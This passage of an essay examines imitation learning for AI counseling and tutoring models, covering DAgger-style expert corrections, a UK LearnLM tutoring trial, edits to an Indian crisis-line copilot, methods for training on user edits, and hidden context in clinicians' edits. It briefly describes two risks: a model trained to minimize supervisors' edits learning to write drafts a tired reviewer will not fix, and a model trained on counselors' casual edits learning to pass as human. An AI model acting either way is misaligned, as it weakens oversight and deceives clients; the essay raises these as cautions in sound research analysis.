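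For an imitator, the results on the learners' own histories matter more. Li and colleagues had the 4B learners work alone on 100 tasks and measured their reverse KL divergence from the teacher. With behavior cloning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, so further training on the teacher's attempts made the cloned learner less like the teacher when it worked alone. With the DAgger-style method, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

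The winning method was a cautious version of DAgger. The teacher's share of turns, β, fell from 1.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.6 for the last three rounds, so the teacher still took most of the turns at the end. Each round used a fresh batch of 512 tasks instead of adding to the old data. DAgger's formal guarantee doesn't cover this version because the teacher's share never approaches zero. At β = 0.6, the learner controls all of any given five turns only about 1% of the time, so it seldom had the chance to stray far from what the teacher would have done.

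Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far learners drifted from the expert. The learners had already been trained to imitate attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each model 50 times on each of ten problems and used another model to convert the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar texts lay close together. They then computed the distance between the learner's set of points and Claude's. It dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising. Two samples of Claude's own attempts stayed close together throughout. The distance may include harmless differences in style, so it shows that the histories diverged but not how much this hurt performance.

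The remedy is to let the learner start, switch to the expert at a random turn, and train the learner only on the expert's turns in attempts that pass the tests. In one example, a tool for checking configuration files failed to skip the files a user had listed. The learner spent 29 turns searching and rereading the same few files. Claude, the expert, then took over without being told that another model had written the history. It found that the program accepted a single piece of text but not a list, and fixed the bug.

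A 32-billion-parameter learner solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. After training on 961 such corrected attempts and 961 attempts by Claude alone, it solved 39.0%, which was 23 tasks more than after training on 2,000 attempts by Claude alone. The best mixture combined the same 961 corrections with 2,000 attempts by Claude and reached 40.0%. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained on the learner's opening turns, the result fell to 31.8%, even though every attempt in the data had ended in success. A 7-billion-parameter learner did equally well with or without those turns. Evidently, a successful attempt can include steps that aren't worth copying, and the same may be true of a counseling session that ends well despite a clumsy reply.

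### One relabeled exchange

Suppose a service gives the 58-year-old widower the model that learned from university counselors. The model asks how his week has been, and he types "fine". It moves on, as it would with a student, and asks what he would like to work on. He answers that his daughter signed him up. The model offers some tips for managing stress, and he writes "if you like".

Afterwards a supervisor goes through the conversation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as saying whether they agree with what the learner did and, if not, what it should have done. After "fine", the supervisor writes, "Fine as in good, or fine as in getting through it?" After the remark about his daughter, she writes, "What has she noticed?" After "if you like", she writes, "I was too quick with the tips. What are your days like at the moment?"

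Each of her replies becomes a training example, together with everything before it, including the model's mistakes. The first two show the model what it should have asked, and the third shows it how to recover after asking the wrong thing. The model's own replies are only context, and training doesn't reward it for repeating them.

The supervisor has to work from the same text the model had. If she knows from an intake form that the man's wife has died and writes a reply about grief, she is using context hidden from the model, and the model learns to guess that users are bereaved.

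The widower never sees the supervisor's replies, so we don't know how he would have reacted. "What has she noticed?" might have drawn him out, or he might have logged off. In the next round, the retrained model asks a client something similar, the client answers, and the supervisor labels what follows. One round isn't enough, because each correction leads to conversations that nobody has labeled yet.

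### What changes with real clients

The expense may be lower than it looks. Li and colleagues ran five rounds of 512 attempts, for 2,560 in all. If each were a conversation with thirty replies, and a clinician took three minutes to read each reply and write a better one, the labeling would take 3,840 hours, or about two years' work for one person. That is far less than the 100,000 hours the Therabot project spent. But experienced clinicians cost more than research assistants, and they would have to be available for every round.

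Some variants of DAgger query the expert less often. ThriftyDAgger, which *Physical AI* describes, queries the expert when a situation looks risky or unfamiliar. It treats a situation as unfamiliar when several versions of the learner respond differently. This could easily miss the widower, because if every version learned from students to move on after "fine", they will all respond to him the same way.

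Clinicians also disagree. In the coding experiments, one model acted as the expert for a given learner, and tests settled whether a repair worked. After "if you like", one therapist might help the widower plan an outing for the week, while another might ask about his wife. If the labels divide evenly between two replies, the learner can do no better than give each a probability of one half, and more data won't lower the loss further. That is fine if both replies are good, but keeping to one approach throughout a conversation is harder. In an ordinary transcript, the model can learn to infer the therapist's approach from earlier replies and continue it. In a relabeled conversation, the model wrote the earlier replies, so they give little indication of which approach the supervisor favors. A shared treatment manual would help, as would assigning each supervisor a distinct style and giving the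 model that style as an input.

A more basic difficulty is that a researcher can't return a client to an earlier state and try a different action, as they can with a program. A therapist can take over from the model and see how the client responds, but can't see how the same client would have responded to the model's reply. To copy the filter that Lauffer and colleagues used, a service would also need a substitute for the software tests. If it kept the conversations that clients rated highly, it would be selecting training data by how the conversations affected users.

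Plain DAgger avoids that because it needs only the expert's reply, but nothing exposes a bad label. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people perform best when they can see the effects of their actions, which a DAgger expert can't because those actions are never carried out. In their simulated driving task, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the learner took control more often, and they suspect that the human driver's labels had deteriorated. Their own version lets the driver take over when the learner gets into trouble and records labels only during the recovery. It had fewer collisions and departures from the road. A supervisor reading a transcript has no steering delay, but she doesn't find out whether her reply would have worked either.

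Training can itself cause harm. DAgger is useful because the learner gets into trouble and the expert then labels what it should have done. In the racing game, a fallen kart is put back on the track, but a bad reply to a suicidal client can't be undone. Keeping the expert's share high reduces the risk, and a share of 60% was enough to produce gains in software. Another option is to let the expert take over, but Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognize and react to danger.

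Expert correction is easier in text chat than in driving because a supervisor can read each draft before it goes out. Replacing every bad draft is safest, but then the client never reacts to one and the model never has to repair the damage, so the service collects many labels on first mistakes and very few on recovery. It could stop only dangerous replies and let harmless, clumsy ones through, if its staff can tell the two apart in time. Simulated clients could supply more examples of recovery, to the extent that they react as people do.

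### Who takes part in the rounds

Expert relabeling addresses policy-induced shift, but it reduces client shift only if the new clients take part in the rounds. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the conversations and the retrained model's average error rate over all of them is ε. The group contributes p times its own error rate to that average, so its error rate can be at most ε / p. With ε = 0.02 and p = 5%, the limit is 0.40. With p = 1%, the formula gives 2, which sets no limit because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the group is absent, the average doesn't reflect its error rate.

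A 1% share of 2,560 conversations would be about 26 people. If the service runs the model only with students, it will have included no widowers even after five rounds. The kart that stopped falling off the track had also trained and raced on only one track.

Some skills may transfer anyway. Li and colleagues treat SWE-bench Verified as a different domain from their training tasks, and the DAgger-style method's advantage over on-policy distillation was larger there than on the held-out SWE-Gym tasks. Similarly, a counselor model that learned to apologize for hasty suggestions in sessions with students may well do so with a widower. However, the new coding tasks had the same tools and definition of success as the old ones, whereas a new kind of client can change which reply is right. Each time a supervisor approves of moving on after a student types "fine", the model becomes more likely to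 move on when the widower types it too.

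## British tutors and Indian crisis counselors editing AI drafts

In some services, experts already correct an AI's replies while real users wait. The model drafts a message, and a tutor or counselor sends it, edits it or writes a different one. Each correction produces a pair of texts, the draft and the message the expert sent instead, which is much like the label DAgger needs. These pairs come from the expert's ordinary work, so they cost a developer very little.

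Two deployments in 2025, one in British math lessons and one on an Indian crisis line, recorded both the AI's drafts and the experts' edits. Neither model purely imitates tutors or counselors. Google built LearnLM, the tutoring model, by further training its general model Gemini 2.0 Flash for teaching, and LearnLM also worked from a detailed prompt. The crisis line's "copilot" drafts replies in line with the organization's training guidelines. Neither team reported retraining its model on the edits, so the records show what experts changed but not whether training on those changes would improve a model.

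### A Socratic tutor under supervision

Eedi runs an online platform where students work through short units of multiple-choice math questions. Each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception, so a student's choice is a good clue to what they have misunderstood. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a seven-week trial on the platform in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 from five UK secondary schools.

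Students received help when they got the first question of a unit wrong. For 91 students, this was a pre-written hint about the misconception. The other 74 got a text chat with one of 17 experienced teachers, who either wrote the messages alone or supervised LearnLM's drafts. The platform chose between the two at random for each session, so the same student could get both kinds of tutoring. The screen looked the same either way, although students knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI.

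LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception and a prediction of the student's quiz score. This is a modest form of conditioning on user features. For example, if the predicted score was below 50%, the prompt instructed LearnLM to use brief, simple language. The prompt also instructed it to write short Socratic messages, which use questions to lead the student to the answer, and not to give the answer away.

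LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. The paper's headline approval rate is 76.4% because it also counts messages with edits of one or two characters, nearly all of them to emojis, as approved. Eedi's press release gives 82.3% for apparently the same measure, but only the 76.4% figure matches the paper's counts. Most edits were small, with a median of 59 changed characters.

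After the trial, tutors reviewed the edits and found no harmful drafts and five with factual errors, including one that gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9. The paper reports an error rate of 0.1% of all drafts. However, the review covered only the drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error that a tutor had approved.

The researchers also sorted the edits by main purpose, using labels that another AI model proposed and two expert tutors checked. The largest group, 44.3%, adjusted the pace, typically by letting a student move on. After one student found the right answer, LearnLM drafted a message asking them to explain in their own words why it was right. The tutor replaced the request with a one-line explanation. Another 33.6% clarified or corrected a message. One tutor replaced a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you" with "So how many students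 are in the class?" A further 19.5% changed the tone, for instance from "Okay" to "Great".

In interviews, tutors said that students became frustrated when LearnLM kept asking questions after they had found the answer. This may be partly due to the prompt. The developers instructed LearnLM to end the session once the student had resolved the misconception or guessed the right answer, but also allowed it to "dig deeper" in case the student was guessing. A tutor who cut the extra question was often choosing between these two instructions, and not necessarily correcting something LearnLM had learned wrongly from other teachers.

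### What the students learned

The trial measured whether students corrected their mistake on a second attempt, whether they got any later question in the unit right, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. The last measure is the best test of learning because the topic is new and the tutor is no longer helping. The table gives success rates adjusted for each student's earlier performance, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right).

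| Help received | Corrected the mistake | Resolved the misconception | Next unit's first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) |
| LearnLM with supervision | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

Supervised LearnLM and human tutors did about equally well on the two immediate measures. On the next unit, LearnLM was ahead by 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM Team estimates a 93.6% probability that it was really better. This is encouraging, but the data are also compatible with no difference or a slight disadvantage.

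The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the next-unit comparison between the two kinds of tutoring uses 704 results from at most 74 students, and results from one student tend to resemble each other. The analysis adjusts for earlier performance but doesn't appear to allow for this resemblance in any other way. It also includes only students who started the next unit on the same day. Of the results used for the immediate measures, that left 376 of 504 (75%) after human tutoring and 328 of 467 (70%) after LearnLM. The gap between these shares is small enough to be chance, but if persistent questioning led some weaker students to stop for the day, their absence would make LearnLM look better than it was.

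Eedi claims that the AI doubled the human tutor's impact, since tutors alone beat the hints by about 4.5 points on the next unit and supervised LearnLM beat the hints by about 10. But the paper's interval for the human tutors' advantage runs from −0.7 to +9.7, so the ratio means little because that advantage could be close to zero.

In the trial, a qualified teacher checked every message, and no group of students used LearnLM unsupervised. The trial therefore can't show whether AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* says the results suggest it can. For the same reason, we don't know what the 926 edits contributed. Without them, students might have learned less, given up in annoyance, or done just as well.

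### A copilot that counselors call when they want it

Tutors supervising LearnLM had to deal with every draft, while counselors on the Indian crisis line saw a draft only if they asked for one. The line offers free support over WhatsApp at any hour. From March 8, 2025, counselors could have the copilot write a reply in a separate panel during a chat, then send, edit or discard it. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 94,209 messages from 108 counselors who used the copilot over the following seven months. It also draws on a survey of 56 counselors, interviews with 20 and observations of 8 at work.

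The researchers found 27,778 substantial edits. They excluded drafts that counselors had rejected, along with messages that scored above 0.9 against the draft on BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The excluded 70.5% therefore includes both drafts that counselors barely changed and drafts they rejected, and the study gives no approval rate to compare with LearnLM's 74.4%.

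A language model, GPT-4.1, labeled the edits, and the researchers checked a random subset. One edit could get several labels.

| Change the counselor made | Share of substantial edits |
|---|---|
| Removed the question | 55.0% |
| Removed empathy statements | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added empathy statements | 7.5% |

(The published counts give slightly lower shares when divided by 27,778, such as 53.5% for removed questions.)

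Crisis counselors removed empathy more than four times as often as they added it, but the labeling instructions defined less empathy as fewer statements of support or validation. In the instructions' example, the draft contained sympathy for a client who was managing a lot alone, followed by a question about whether they had talked to anyone who could help them say they wanted to leave their job. The counselor sent only the question. A client who has read several sentences of sympathy in the past ten minutes may well feel better understood by a direct question than by more sympathy.

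The survey fits this reading. Although 98.2% of respondents rated the copilot as helpful, the most common complaint was repetitive replies (23.2%), followed by a lack of context (17.9%). Respondents raised these complaints unprompted in answers to open questions, so the true shares are probably higher. In the interviews, 55% mentioned repetition and 40% missing context. Some counselors also complained that the copilot moved to solutions before clients had a chance to open up.

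### Were the experts right to ask less?

In both services, the most common kind of edit reduced how much the AI asked. Tutors cut short a line of questioning, and counselors deleted the question at the end of a message. Because the two models had different instructions and served very different people, this shared pattern might suggest that AI helpers in general ask too many questions, but it does not establish that.

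But the drafts may have made this result likely. LearnLM's prompt required questions, and almost every example draft in Pham and colleagues' paper ends with one. An expert can easily remove a question from such a draft but has little reason to add another. If the models had lectured their users, the same experts might have spent their time adding questions.

The experts also disagreed about the AI's questions. Two of the counselors the researchers watched often removed or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client lead, while others valued the copilot's questions. The tutors generally liked LearnLM's questions but objected when it kept asking them after a student had lost patience. All five tutors interviewed praised its Socratic style, even though most had taught for more than ten years.

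Students differ in patience, so these edits are a small example of experts fitting a reply to an individual. The chat often contains the evidence for the tutor's decision, such as a student typing that they understand and want to go, and a model could learn from that. But it couldn't learn from the chat alone how to greet a student the tutor had already helped twice, because LearnLM's prompt contained nothing about past sessions.

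It is unknown whether students learned more because tutors cut these questions. If LearnLM's advantage on the next unit is real, it may come from making students explain themselves, and some of the deleted questions might have done more good than harm. A trial could test this by randomly sending either the tutor's edit or the original draft when both are harmless. Such a trial would be much harder to justify on a crisis line.

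There is some evidence that less pressure has a drawback. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) concerns motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. It reports that training models on preferred and rejected replies to clients who argue for staying as they are can make a model more attuned to the client but less persistent in pursuing the goal. A model trained on the edits from Eedi or the crisis line could change in the same way, and a record of edits alone wouldn't reveal it.

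### Approving a draft is easier than writing one

DAgger needs the reply the expert would have given, but when an expert approves a draft, we learn only that it was good enough to send, or at least not bad enough to be worth changing.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied nine eye doctors in India who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third gave the model instructions for revising its draft. Doctors who could edit directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%), close to the 25.6% that Eedi's tutors changed. But the answers they sent averaged 335 characters, while those written from scratch averaged 90, so the doctors were clearly approving drafts that differed from what they would have written themselves.

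One doctor saw a draft that told patients they could wash their hair after one week. He would have said two, but he left it because it wasn't completely wrong. Drafts saved doctors effort, since writing an answer took 52 seconds on average and dealing with a draft took 28. But editing a draft took 50 seconds, about as long as writing an answer from scratch.

Suppose a hundred patients ask about washing their hair, the model always drafts "one week", and the doctor prefers two weeks but corrects only 20 of the drafts. The other 80 go out with "one week", so a model trained to reproduce the sent messages learns to give that answer 80% of the time, even though the doctor would never have chosen it. The log loss would look excellent because the model is largely reproducing its own drafts.

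Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, still rated those that began with a draft as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. A busy doctor's own answer can be too short to help, so a service might reasonably prefer to train on the approved drafts, but it couldn't then claim that the resulting model does what its experts would do.

It is unclear how strongly automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, affected the tutors at Eedi. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The tutors had reason to be careful, because they were responsible for every message and had to revise each one until they would be happy to send it as their own. But 82.4% of them named supporting several students at once as the most useful feature.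 In a small simulation after the trial, tutors with drafts handled an average of 3.5 chats at once, compared with 2.3 without them. Handling more chats leaves tutors less attention for each draft.

Expertise probably offers only partial protection. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions anchored crowdworkers' judgments on an ambiguous labeling task, but it left open whether specialists would be more independent. The eye doctors averaged nearly 12 years' experience but still let through advice they wouldn't have given.

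Working with the model may also change the experts. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM. One used to look for a student's misconception herself and now asks the student what led to the answer. This may well have made her a better tutor, but a tutor's labels can also become more like the model's output over time. If the edit rate fell over a school year, the developers couldn't tell from that alone whether the model had improved or the tutors had come to write like it.

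A service could measure the bias by hiding the draft at randomly chosen turns until the expert has written a reply. Doing this for 5% of LearnLM's drafts would have produced about 180 independent replies, each of which could be compared with the draft for the same turn. The sessions with only human tutors don't allow this comparison, because they led to different conversations.

### Missing moments and personal style

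Because counselors chose when to call the copilot, their edits aren't a representative sample of counseling moments. Of the 20 counselors interviewed, 90% said they used it when they felt stuck and 85% when overloaded. One said that in high-risk cases they would concentrate on the client and could write a better reply than the copilot. Others found it useful in those cases. In the survey, 19.6% named suicidal or self-injuring clients among the cases where it helped most, and 14.3% among those where it helped least.

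A model trained on the edits would therefore learn little about the most dangerous moments from counselors who handle them by themselves. If the model worked without a counselor, it would have to handle those moments too, so distribution shift can arise even if the clients stay the same.

Some counselors also contribute far more data than others. Among those interviewed or observed, use ranged from fewer than 100 drafts to more than 10,000. One of the two heaviest users was a volunteer who reported less than six months' experience. Unless developers limit each counselor's contribution, the model will mostly imitate the copilot's heaviest users, whether or not they are experts.

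Many edits were a matter of taste, and 85% of interviewees described adapting drafts to their personal style. That is fine for each counselor, but pooling edits from a hundred counselors raises the same problem as pooling labels from supervisors who disagree.

Counselors make some style edits for reasons that would not apply if the AI talked to clients alone. Clients sometimes asked whether they were talking to an AI, and 70% of interviewees mentioned using the copilot less after such questions. Some suspected that perfect grammar and formal phrasing made their messages sound like AI. A counselor who makes a draft more casual for this reason is a human trying to sound human, but a model trained on such edits and left to talk to clients by itself would have learned to pass as human.

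### Three ways to train on an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from edits and tests them on simulated users with hidden preferences, not on tutoring or counseling. Its mathematics still shows what would happen to the biases in the records of tutors' and counselors' edits under these methods.

Supervised training, as in behavior cloning, treats the final message as the right answer. With LearnLM's records, 2,691 of the 3,617 right answers would be the model's own unedited drafts. Training only on the 926 edited messages would avoid this, but Misra and colleagues warn that a user may only partly fix a bad draft, and the model would then learn to copy the flaws that remain.

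Preference training assumes only that the edited message is better than the draft. Let x be the conversation so far, y the draft and y′ the edited message. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the model that wrote the draft. For each pair, training tries to raise

ln σ( b ln[π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)] − b ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and b is a positive constant. The expression grows as the model comes to favor the edit over the draft. If the expert changed nothing, y′ and y are the same, the two terms cancel, and the expression equals ln ½ whatever the model does.

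Approvals therefore have no effect on preference training. This keeps the model from learning from its own unedited drafts, but it also discards every case in which an expert saw a question and left it in. In over half of the crisis line's substantial edits, the draft contains a question and the preferred message doesn't. A model trained on those pairs could easily learn to stop asking questions altogether. Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford SCALE describes, might help because it offers tutors three suggestions to choose from, edit or regenerate. The tutor's choice gives a comparison even when they don't edit the suggestion they pick.

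The remaining method trains the model to minimize the size of the expert's edits, but size is a poor guide to importance here. Deleting an emoji from a LearnLM draft counted as one changed character, and so did correcting the highest common factor from 2 to 3. The pacing edit described earlier counted as 74. A more serious problem is that the model is rewarded whenever the expert leaves a draft alone, for whatever reason. It could earn that reward by writing better messages or by writing messages that a tired tutor won't bother to fix. This is outcome optimization, except that the model learns to influence its supervisor's behavior.

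Misra and colleagues prove their results under an assumption about how people edit:

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x).

Here q(y′|x, y) is the probability that the user turns y into y′, and π* is the ideal model. If users turn y into y′ more often than the reverse, y′ is the better reply by the same ratio. Under this assumption, general laziness does no harm, because an expert who makes only a tenth of the edits they would like to make, in both directions, leaves the ratio unchanged.

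Edit rates are misleading when an edit is easier to make than its reverse. The eye doctors who edited drafts directly made 39 deletions and only 14 additions. Suppose two replies to a client are equally good and differ only in a final question. If counselors delete the question from 20% of the drafts that have it but would add it to only 2% of those that lack it, the model would use the ratio of those rates to treat the reply without the question as ten times as likely to be what an ideal counselor would say, even though the counselors only found it easier to delete a sentence than to write one.

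Most related work in tutoring and counseling trains on labels other than edits. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) scores candidate replies from human tutors and several models, using a rubric and a prediction of whether the student will answer correctly. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) generates eight replies to each client message and trains on those a reward model ranks highest and lowest. Training on edits is further along in other fields. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses edits to build a reward for good writing, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies edits to clinical documents and cautions against treating all of them as correct labels.

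The closest work in tutoring changes the model's prompt rather than its parameters. With *PromptDecipher*, by Koyama, Xiao and Stamper (2026), a teacher tests a tutoring bot in a simulated chat and edits any reply they don't like. The system turns the correction into a proposed change to the bot's prompt, which the teacher can inspect before applying it, and the bot can't go live until the teacher has passed every test case. This would suit some of the edits at Eedi better than retraining. For example, LearnLM was prompted to use "a creative variety of emojis", which tutors spent seven weeks deleting.

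## Clinicians' edits that rest on information the model never saw

A doctor who corrects an AI's draft of a medical note may add a test result that arrived after the visit, or something the patient told her outside the recorded conversation. Her edit improves the note, but the model could not have made it because the fact was not in its input. If a developer trains the model to reproduce such edits, it learns to add test results even when its input contains none.

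*Actionable Feedback* estimates how common this hidden context is, using a product that listens to medical visits and drafts the clinician's note. The data covered 30,000 anonymized visits from US institutions between 2023 and 2026, across more than 50 specialties. For each visit, the researchers compared the draft of the diagnosis and plan section with the edited version.

A language model split the changes into "atomic edits", each the smallest change a clinician made for a single reason, and classified them in three ways. Clinical edits change the medical content: they correct a fact, fill in an omission, cut something inessential, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds. Non-clinical edits change only format or style. A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it and ungrounded if not. Edits are also either global, meaning most clinicians would make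 them, or personal, meaning they reflect one clinician's preferences.

The language model flagged ungrounded edits in 57% of the notes. One researcher checked 20 notes by hand and confirmed 80% of them, so an estimated 45.6% of notes (0.57 × 0.80) contain ungrounded edits. With so few notes checked, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about a third to about half. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits in any notes the language model failed to flag. Even a third would be a lot of training examples with content that the model being trained could only have made up.

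### Training on the edits

Real edited notes are private, so the researchers built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They took 5,821 admissions, each with the notes written during the stay and the doctor's summary of it. Three small language models drafted summaries from the notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the doctor's summary, which often included details missing from the notes. The edits are simulated, but the added details come from real doctors. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable.

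The researchers then trained each of the three models on its own edited drafts. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Training data | Overlap with the medical terms in doctors' summaries | Share of claims supported by the notes | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| Edits, with ungrounded ones undone | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.3 |

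Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the doctors' but raised the share of unsupported claims from 10% to about 25%. All three models got significantly worse on all three measures of support. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and judged the untrained models' summaries better supported in eight.

Undoing the ungrounded edits before training kept most of the improvement and removed most of the damage. The nurse practitioners rated the resulting summaries at least as well supported as the originals in nine admissions out of ten. But Qwen's summaries doubled in length, from 109 words to 220. If the number of claims grew in proportion, a typical summary would contain more than twice as many unsupported claims as before, even though their share barely changed.

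The researchers also trained the models on summaries the doctors had written without an AI draft. Support fell again for every model on every measure. So the problem arises whenever a model learns to copy an expert who had information it wasn't given, whether or not the expert was editing an AI draft.

The filter's judgments of support agreed with clinicians' in 75% to 80% of cases. Its judgments of whether an edit was global or personal agreed in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance.

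What we can learn about therapists from the study is limited because it used documents, not conversations. A medical note consists largely of claims that a filter can check against the patient's records, but much of what a therapist says makes no claim. "Would you try writing your worries down this week?" may suit one client and be badly timed for another, and a filter that looks for unsupported facts would pass it in both cases. Patients also don't reply to a discharge summary, so we can't learn from the study what happens in a conversation after the model has guessed wrong. The 45% figure may not apply to counseling either. The share could be lower on a text-only crisis line, where the counselor and model read the same chat, and higher for in-person therapy.

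### Two clients with the same transcript

Suppose an imitator is trained on transcripts of in-person therapy. Half the clients are grieving and need to talk about their loss. The other half are ready for homework, such as an exercise to try before the next session. All of them begin by saying it has been a hard week. The therapist can tell from each client's face which group the client is in and always responds correctly, but the transcript contains only the words.

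A perfect imitator gives each response a probability of one half, because each followed those words half the time. It therefore chooses correctly half the time, however many transcripts it learns from. Changing how often it assigns homework doesn't help. If it assigns homework with probability p, it is right with probability p for a ready client and 1 − p for a grieving one, which averages to one half for any p.

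Tutors also act on information the model never sees. Two students may give the same wrong answer, one because of an arithmetic slip and the other because they never understood the method. A tutor sitting beside them can see the difference in their working, but a model that receives only the answers can't distinguish the two cases and so can't reliably match the help to the student.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns that are missing from purely visual training data. The paper presents an algorithm that determines whether imitation is possible when the expert and the imitator observe different things over a series of actions. But the algorithm needs a diagram of which variables influence which, and drawing one for a therapist would mean listing every cue she responds to.

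Now give the model one fact about each client, such as an answer on an intake form, that points to the right group 80% of the time. Among clients flagged as ready, the therapists assigned homework to 80%. A model that samples its responses as often as the therapists used them will do the same, but it won't pick the same 80%. It is right when it follows a correct flag or happens to go against a wrong one:

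0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A model that always chooses the likelier response is right 80% of the time. This improvement over sampling requires no new data and no measure of how clients fare, only a different rule for choosing a response from the probabilities the model has already learned. The rule should apply to kinds of response, not exact wordings, since always choosing the likeliest wording can produce a string of "mm hmm". The rule also makes errors more consistent. A wrongly flagged client gets the right response 20% of the time with sampling, but never if the model always follows the flag. If older men tend to hide grief on forms, most of the errors will affect them.

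### Reading its own choice as evidence

A wrong guess on the first turn also affects later ones. In the transcripts, every client who received homework was ready for it, so the model learns to treat earlier homework as a strong sign that the client is ready. When the model assigned that homework by guessing, the homework is no evidence about the client. But the text looks the same, so the model continues as it would with a ready client.

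*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices lacks this information, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box it picked holds the prize, although the true chance is one half.

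The mistake comes down to one term in Bayes' rule. Suppose the therapists are slightly fallible and assign homework to 95% of ready clients and 5% of grieving ones. If a therapist assigned the homework, the probability that the client is ready is

P(ready | homework) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95.

If the model assigned the homework without knowing the client's state, the probability that the client is ready should stay at 0.5. Ortega and colleagues write this as P(ready | do(homework)), where "do" marks an action the model took itself. The correct calculation leaves out the 0.95 and the 0.05 because they describe how therapists choose.

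The client's reaction is still evidence of whether they are grieving or ready for the exercise. Suppose 80% of grieving clients and 20% of ready ones would object that they don't see the point of it. The table follows a conversation in which the model assigns homework and the client objects, twice.

| Event | Correct probability that the client is ready | Probability if the model treats its choices as a therapist's |
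|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| Model assigns homework | 50% | 95% |
| Client objects | 20% | 83% |
| Model assigns homework again | 20% | 99% |
| Client objects again | 6% | 96% |

After the first objection, the model has about a 79% chance of assigning homework again. After two objections, its estimate of the probability that the client is ready is slightly higher than before she objected. The intake flag wouldn't prevent this, because if it pointed to grief and the model sampled homework anyway, the estimate would still be 83%.

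Therabot's second model, which traced users' problems to their mothers, may have had the same difficulty. Once it made such a remark, the conversation contained a statement that a therapist in the training videos would have had a reason to make.

### When the client's objections get through

In the table, each assignment multiplies the odds that the client is ready by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), and each objection divides them by 4. The odds therefore keep rising as long as the model keeps assigning homework, even if the client objects each time. If the therapists had chosen wrongly 30% of the time, each assignment would multiply the odds by only 2.3 and the same objections would gradually lower them, so clients could more easily correct a model trained on less reliable therapists.

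Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found the same pattern in a game with five options, one of which was correct throughout each episode. The expert knew the correct option, but the imitator saw only feedback that was sometimes wrong. In some versions of the game, the imitator chose an option at random and repeated it for 2,000 steps despite the feedback, so it did no better than chance. Small changes in how often the expert erred or how noisy the feedback was could determine whether the imitator recovered, and it did so in more versions when the expert made more mistakes. An imitator that didn't treat its own choices as evidence of the correct option matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

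Both imitators in that game were formulas, but the researchers also trained networks to make a simulated animal run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Behavior cloning performed worse when the learner was also given a record of the last five steps, even though the record should have helped it work out the target. DAgger showed no sharp decline.

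Expert relabeling helps because homework in the history no longer predicts that a client is ready for it. When the model leads the conversations, it assigns homework to grieving clients as often as to ready ones, and a supervisor writes the right next reply for both. The model then has to rely on how the client reacts. Swamy and colleagues prove that methods of this kind can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden context and the expert can recover from early mistakes. A session of thirty turns may not be long enough, and a client who feels misunderstood may not return for another.

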